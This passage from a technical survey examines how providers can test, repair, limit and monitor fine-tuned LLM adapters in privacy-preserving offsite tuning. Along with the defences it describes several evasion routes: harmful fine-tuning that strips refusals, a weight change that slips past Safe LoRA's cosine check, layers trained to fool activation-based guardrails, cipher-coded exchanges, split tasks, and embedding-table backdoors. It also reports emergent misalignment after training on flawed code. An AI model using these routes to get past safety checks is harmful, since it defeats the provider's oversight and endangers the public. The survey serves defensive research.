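All of these tests assume that the user hands over the adapter. In *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) propose Offline GuardedTuning, a version of offsite tuning in which the user keeps the adapter after training. They object that ordinary offsite tuning protects the training data but exposes every later request to the provider.

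The user trains with an emulator as before, then keeps the tuned input and output layers. To use the model, the user runs a request through the input layers and sends the resulting activations to the provider. The provider runs them through the original middle layers and sends the result back, and the user's output layers turn it into text.

During training, the method also makes the activations harder to read, by adding a penalty to the task error:

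loss = task error + λ × dCor(emb(x), a(x))

Here emb(x) is the numerical form of the text as it enters the model, a(x) is the activations that leave the input layers, and dCor measures how closely the two are related. The team then tried to reconstruct the text from the activations and scored the overlap with the original, where 100 is a perfect copy. For OPT-6.7B, this attack scored between 19.7 and 37.5 on four tasks. Ordinary offsite tuning scores 100 because the provider receives the text itself.

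The protection reduces accuracy very little. With it, OPT-6.7B scored 67.1% on ARC-Easy, compared with 67.2% under ordinary offsite tuning. A hospital would have good reason to prefer this design.

If only the user held the tuned layers, the provider would have almost nothing to test. It couldn't inspect the layers' weights, assemble the plug-in model or send that model a harmful request. It could test only its own middle layers, which haven't changed. It could ask the user to run test requests and report the answers, but a dishonest user could run them on different layers. Even if the user submitted a copy of the tuned layers for inspection, they could use other ones afterwards.

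The design may also help an attacker train. Every request returns activations from the full model's middle layers, and a user could save these and continue training the output layers on them. A malicious user would then no longer depend on how closely the emulator resembles the full model, and could check each attempt on their own machine. Shi and colleagues use a similar procedure in another version, Gradfree GuardedTuning, which tunes only the output layers on activations from the provider.

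Shi and colleagues designed their method to protect customers' data from a provider that might pry into it, and it does make prying harder. To test whether the merged model has lost refusals, a provider would have to require the user to hand over the adapter, and the user would lose some of that privacy.

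## Repairing the adapter, limiting it and monitoring the served model

Instead of discarding an adapter that fails its safety test, a provider can try to repair the weights, or serve the model behind filters and monitor its outputs. The provider can also restrict the adapter's form before users start training. Repair is mainly for honest users, who would otherwise lose everything useful their training achieved.

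### Projecting the change onto a safety direction

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, repair an adapter using only the weights of two models: the safety-trained model and the base model it came from. For each weight matrix, they treat the difference between the two as a record of what safety training changed:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

If ΔW is the user's change to the same matrix, its projection keeps only the part that lies along the directions in V:

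projection = ĈΔW, where Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The method then computes the cosine between the change and its projection. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, the method replaces the change with the projection; otherwise it keeps the change. Hsu and colleagues assume that the matrices whose changes deviate most from V are the ones that damage safety.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, and safety training moved them by (3, 4). A user's training then moves them by (2, −1). The projection of this change onto the safety direction is (2×3 − 1×4)/25 × (3, 4) = (0.24, 0.32), and the cosine between the change and that direction is 0.18. With a threshold of 0.35, the provider would replace (2, −1) with (0.24, 0.32). If another user's training moved the weights by (2, 1), the projection would be (1.2, 1.6) and the cosine 0.89, so the provider would leave the change alone.

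A malicious user might exploit the formula because it tests only whether a change lies along the line of the safety training, regardless of direction. A change of (−3, −4) exactly undoes the safety training, but it equals its own projection, so its cosine is 1 and the formula leaves it unchanged. A provider could also check the sign of the product of ΔW and V, although nobody appears to have tested this addition.

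Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which avoids the matrix inverse and takes about 9 milliseconds instead of 2.2 seconds. It favours the directions that safety training changed most. This matters because the exact formula would remove nothing if safety training changed every direction at least slightly, which may happen in a large matrix.

In the harshest test, 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 3.03% to 95.76%, and the repair brought it back to 3.03%. But the model learned no useful skill from those examples, so a repair that erased all the training would have scored just as well. A second test mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 summaries of conversations. Tuning raised the model's summary score from 34% to 50.7%, and the score was still 49.8% after the repair. The repair cut the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8%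 by replacing the changes to only about 11% of the adapted matrices. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed repairs to about 35% of its adapted matrices, and its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 10.3%.

*Safe LoRA* also includes a test on a fully retrained model, which is closer to the original form of offsite tuning. The repaired weights are the original weights plus the projected difference:

W = W₀ + C(W_tuned − W₀)

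The attack success rate fell from 95.45% to 3.03%. This test again used only harmful examples, so it does not measure how much useful learning would remain in whole layers.

An offsite provider has both sets of weights, and the returned layers have the same shape as its own. But V may not contain much about refusals in those layers. If refusals depend mostly on the middle of the model, the difference in the outer layers may reflect other things the model learned after pretraining, such as how to hold a conversation. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes a newer method that shrinks suspect parts of a change as little as possible. It similarly warns that a safety direction estimated this way may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with ordinary learning, and that its correction offers no formal guarantee.

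### Mixing in a safe adapter

Projection can only remove parts of what the user trained. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same cosine test to find suspect layers, but then blend each one with the matching layer of a second adapter, which they train to refuse harmful requests:

ΔW_merged = α ΔW_user + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

The safe adapter needs between 100 and 2,500 examples from a public safety dataset, and the provider can reuse it for every customer.

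The team tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on school maths and on medical research questions. The repair lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points and raised it slightly in six of the eight combinations of model and subject. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 28.3% of the requests in one test set. Safe LoRA reduced this to 15.1% and SafeMERGE to 8.8%. Maths accuracy was 78.2% before repair, 77.9% with Safe LoRA and 78.5% with SafeMERGE.

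The untuned Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 11.3% of those requests, so the merged model was safer than the one the user started from. Some of the benefit must come from the extra safety training in the second adapter. Djuhera and colleagues tested only harmless fine-tuning, so their results apply best to honest users whose adapters weaken refusals by accident.

Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, blend the user's adapter with a safety adapter in every layer the two cover, giving the safety adapter a weight of λ and the user's adapter a weight of 1 − λ. They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with an adapter trained on 30 examples that taught the model to obey every instruction.

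| Weight of the safety adapter, λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the worst harmfulness grade, % | 44.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 32.9 | 2.0 |

The sudden drop between 0.3 and 0.4 means a provider can't assume that adding a small amount of the safety adapter will give a proportionate benefit. At 0.4, the model kept its score on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, but refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The obedience adapter had no useful skill, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of one would be lost. At the same setting, an honest user's adapter would run at 60% of its trained strength, which could make it much less accurate.

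### Repairs compared under common conditions

Most repair methods come with results from their designers, who used their own models and scoring methods. SafeTune, a software library by Seth and colleagues, runs many methods on the same tuned models with the same tests. The comparison below uses SafeTune's average refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. Task arithmetic, the simplest repair here, takes the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its starting point, and adds a multiple of it to the tuned weights. Constrained tuning repeats the user's training with a safeguard built in, and unlearning trains the finished model not to give harmful answers.

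| Refusal rate, % | Before tuning | After tuning | Task arithmetic | Constrained tuning | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Task arithmetic took seconds and worked well when tuning had done little damage, but it recovered less than the slower methods when refusals had fallen a lot. The average refusal rate doesn't count wrongful refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refuses 99% of harmful ones may also have become much less useful.

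Seth and colleagues also repaired their clinical assistant. Their version of SafeMERGE took just over four seconds and raised the assistant's refusal rate on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72.0%, about halfway back to the original 87.0%. The assistant's score on medical exam questions rose from 50.6% to 53.1%. But a careless repair can leave a model less safe than the adapter did. In a separate run, task arithmetic at full strength reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing.

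Repair can also miss the harm that matters most for a particular service. In the lending model, repair raised general refusals from 87.5% to 93.5%, slightly above the level before tuning. But the model still justified decisions by sex, religion or similar traits 91.7% of the time, only slightly less than the 95.8% before repair. Adjusting the model's activations while it ran lowered the rate further, to 83.3%.

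All these figures come from single runs on models that Seth and colleagues had tuned themselves, using LoRA and harmless data. They say it is an open question whether their guidance would hold for a model that someone else had tuned, with unknown damage and no training records, and an offsite provider is always in that position.

### Whole layers and no training data

Offsite tuning rules out some repairs because the provider doesn't have the user's data and, in the original method, gets back whole layers rather than LoRA matrices.

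| Repair | What it requires | Evidence on fully retrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Base and safety-trained weights | Yes, after purely harmful training |
| SafeMERGE | The same weights and a safe adapter | None in the results above |
| Adapter fusion | A safe adapter | None in the results above |
| Task arithmetic | Base and safety-trained weights | None in the results above |
| Unlearning | Harmful examples and ordinary ones | None in the results above |
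| Constrained tuning | The user's data | Not usable offsite |

The provider can write or borrow harmful examples for unlearning and use public text as the ordinary examples, but it can't easily check that the user's skill survives. Fine-mixing, which removed a backdoor from a film-review adapter, has the same problem because it needed clean reviews. Retraining may sometimes need only one safety example. According to *SLDR* (2026), the method in *Safety at One Shot* selects a single safety example and retrains the damaged model on it.

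The methods that only edit weights don't require the change to be low-rank, so their arithmetic also works for whole layers, with ΔW as the full difference from the original layers. Task arithmetic also lets the provider strengthen the middle layers, where most of the refusal behavior may lie. The other weight repairs can't do this because they are applied only to the returned adapter.

Choosing τ, α or λ is harder, because each setting trades refusals against accuracy on the user's task, which the provider can't measure. The provider and the user could divide the testing. The provider would find the weakest repair that passes its safety tests, then give the user trial access to the repaired model to check its accuracy on private data. A dishonest user could claim that every repair is too strong, but the provider would still set the minimum strength.

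Repairing an adapter is less promising when the harm is deliberate. As *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a defender who receives a shared adapter has to find and remove the harm without knowing what the attack was. If the tests don't include a backdoor's trigger, the provider can't tell whether a repair removed the backdoor. Rejecting the adapter is safer whenever the evidence suggests the harm was intended.

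### Limits on the form of the adapter

A provider could instead accept only small adapters, hoping that they are too small to make the model harmful. Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning suggest that the size limit would have to be very low. In the Safe LoRA experiments, an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat reached a 95.76% success rate by training rank-8 matrices on only the query and value parts of each attention block, about 4.2 million parameters or 0.06% of the model. By comparison, the four adapter layers of GPT2-XL hold nearly 8% of its weights.

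Rank-4 LoRA matrices in those four layers cut the adapter to about 0.03% of the model without worsening perplexity, so a strict size limit can preserve performance on at least one task. That limit is also tighter than the one needed to block the Llama-2 attack. But nobody has shown that an adapter of that size is too small to remove refusals.

Restricting rank can make some harms worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. With low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were coherent but misaligned, for example expressing hostility to people. When they trained all the weights on the same data instead, 0.3% were.

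Their explanation is that a small adapter has little room to learn the narrow habit of writing flawed code, so it learns a general shift towards bad behaviour, which also helps the model predict that code. They found that the structure of the change mattered but its overall size did not. Full retraining on openly bad medical advice still caused misaligned answers in more than 20% of cases, so full retraining wasn't safe in general. The study covers one model family and doesn't measure refusals, but it is a good reason not to treat low rank as a safety feature.

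A cap on magnitude would limit how far the weights can move. Djuhera and colleagues tested a related idea by choosing which layers of Llama-3.1-8B to repair according to the size of their change rather than its direction. Harmful answers fell from 28.3% to 17.4%, but maths accuracy fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, below the untuned model's 73.8%. Choosing by direction reduced harmful answers to 8.8% and left maths accuracy at 78.5%. Useful training apparently moved some layers a long way without making them harmful. A mild cap may also achieve little, since the obedience adapter still produced the worst grade of answer 32.9% of the time at 70% strength beside a safety adapter.

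Confining the adapter to the two ends of the model is the most promising limit, but it is still untested. The provider should at least discard any change it didn't ask for, such as a change to the table that turns tokens into numbers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes backdoors in this table that get past conventional detection.

The evidence doesn't show that any limit on an adapter's rank, size or magnitude would prevent harm and still allow useful learning. Removing a model's refusals probably takes a smaller change than teaching it most skills, so a limit tight enough to protect the refusals would often block those skills too. Limits are still worth having because they make adapters more alike and easier to screen.

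For narrow tasks, limiting the output would be more dependable. If a customer needs a model just to sort documents into ten categories, the provider can return only one of the ten labels. The adapter could still sort documents badly, but it couldn't produce instructions for a weapon.

### Filters outside the adapted model

A guardrail model is a classifier that checks requests, answers or both, and blocks those it labels harmful. Because it has its own weights, the user's training cannot alter it.

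In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared such classifiers with a kind they developed at Apple that needs less compute. It is a small network that runs beside the main model and takes that model's internal activations as input, so it doesn't have to process the text from scratch. The scores below are AUCs (1 is perfect) for Qwen2.5-7B.

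| Guardrail | Extra computation | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, 7 billion weights | 100% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Separate model, 25 million weights | Low | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Adapter that reads activations | Under 1% | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The guardrail adapter, which reads the main model's activations, is the best choice if the provider trusts that model. In offsite tuning, though, the user has retrained some of the layers that produce those activations. A guardrail adapter built for the original model may misread them, and a malicious user might deliberately train the layers so that harmful requests produce ordinary-looking activations. The small separate model is only about three points worse on these tests and reads only text, so it seems the better choice for monitoring models that contain adapters from strangers.

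Krishna and colleagues also built an adapter that changes the model's answers. It blends its own scores for each possible next token with the main model's:

output = softmax[λ z_main + (1 − λ) z_safe]

Here z_main and z_safe are the two sets of scores, and softmax turns the blend into probabilities. A guardrail can switch the safety adapter on only when a request looks harmful, so ordinary answers don't change. The team reports that this kept 98% of the main model's performance on a test of general conversation. For an offsite provider, this method has the same weakness as the guardrail adapter, because it depends on activations that the user may have changed.

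Even a fully separate classifier can fail, since the user's adapter controls the text it checks. In the cipher attacks that Egler and colleagues built, for example, both the request and the answer are in a secret code, so a filter trained on plain text may not detect anything harmful. The provider could block text that its classifier can't interpret, but this would also block some users with unusual languages or data formats. Filters also check one exchange at a time unless the provider designs them otherwise, so someone could split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent.

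### Withdrawing the model

If monitoring finds a problem after launch, the provider can remove the adapter, restore the original outer layers and stop serving the tuned model. SafeTune's tools for this store each repaired model as a numbered version, release it only after it meets set safety thresholds, and let the operator return to an earlier version. A provider would need to keep records linking each adapter to its customer and test results, so that it can also find other adapters from the same source.

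Withdrawal stops further harm through the provider's service but doesn't undo answers already given. It also doesn't affect the emulator, which the user can keep running with the trained adapter. Strong monitoring is therefore a reason to accept more risk from the plug-in model, but not to release a more capable emulator.

### Monitoring and private requests

Filters and withdrawal depend on the provider seeing how people use the model, which a hospital or another customer with confidential data may want to prevent.

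The provider can avoid part of this conflict by running its classifiers automatically and deleting each exchange straight afterwards unless a classifier flags it. Staff would then see a small share of the traffic. The customer still has to trust the provider to do this, and a false alarm could expose a patient's details to a reviewer.

In the design by Shi and colleagues, the user sends only activations, so the provider has no text to filter. A guardrail that works on activations might still detect some harmful requests, but any signal strong enough to identify a harmful request would also reveal information about the harmless ones to the provider.

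A provider could reasonably offer private requests for models whose misuse would do little damage, or to customers it has verified and bound by contract. For a model with dangerous abilities, private requests would remove the main protection left after an adapter passes its tests, leaving the provider to rely on tests that can miss a hidden trigger.
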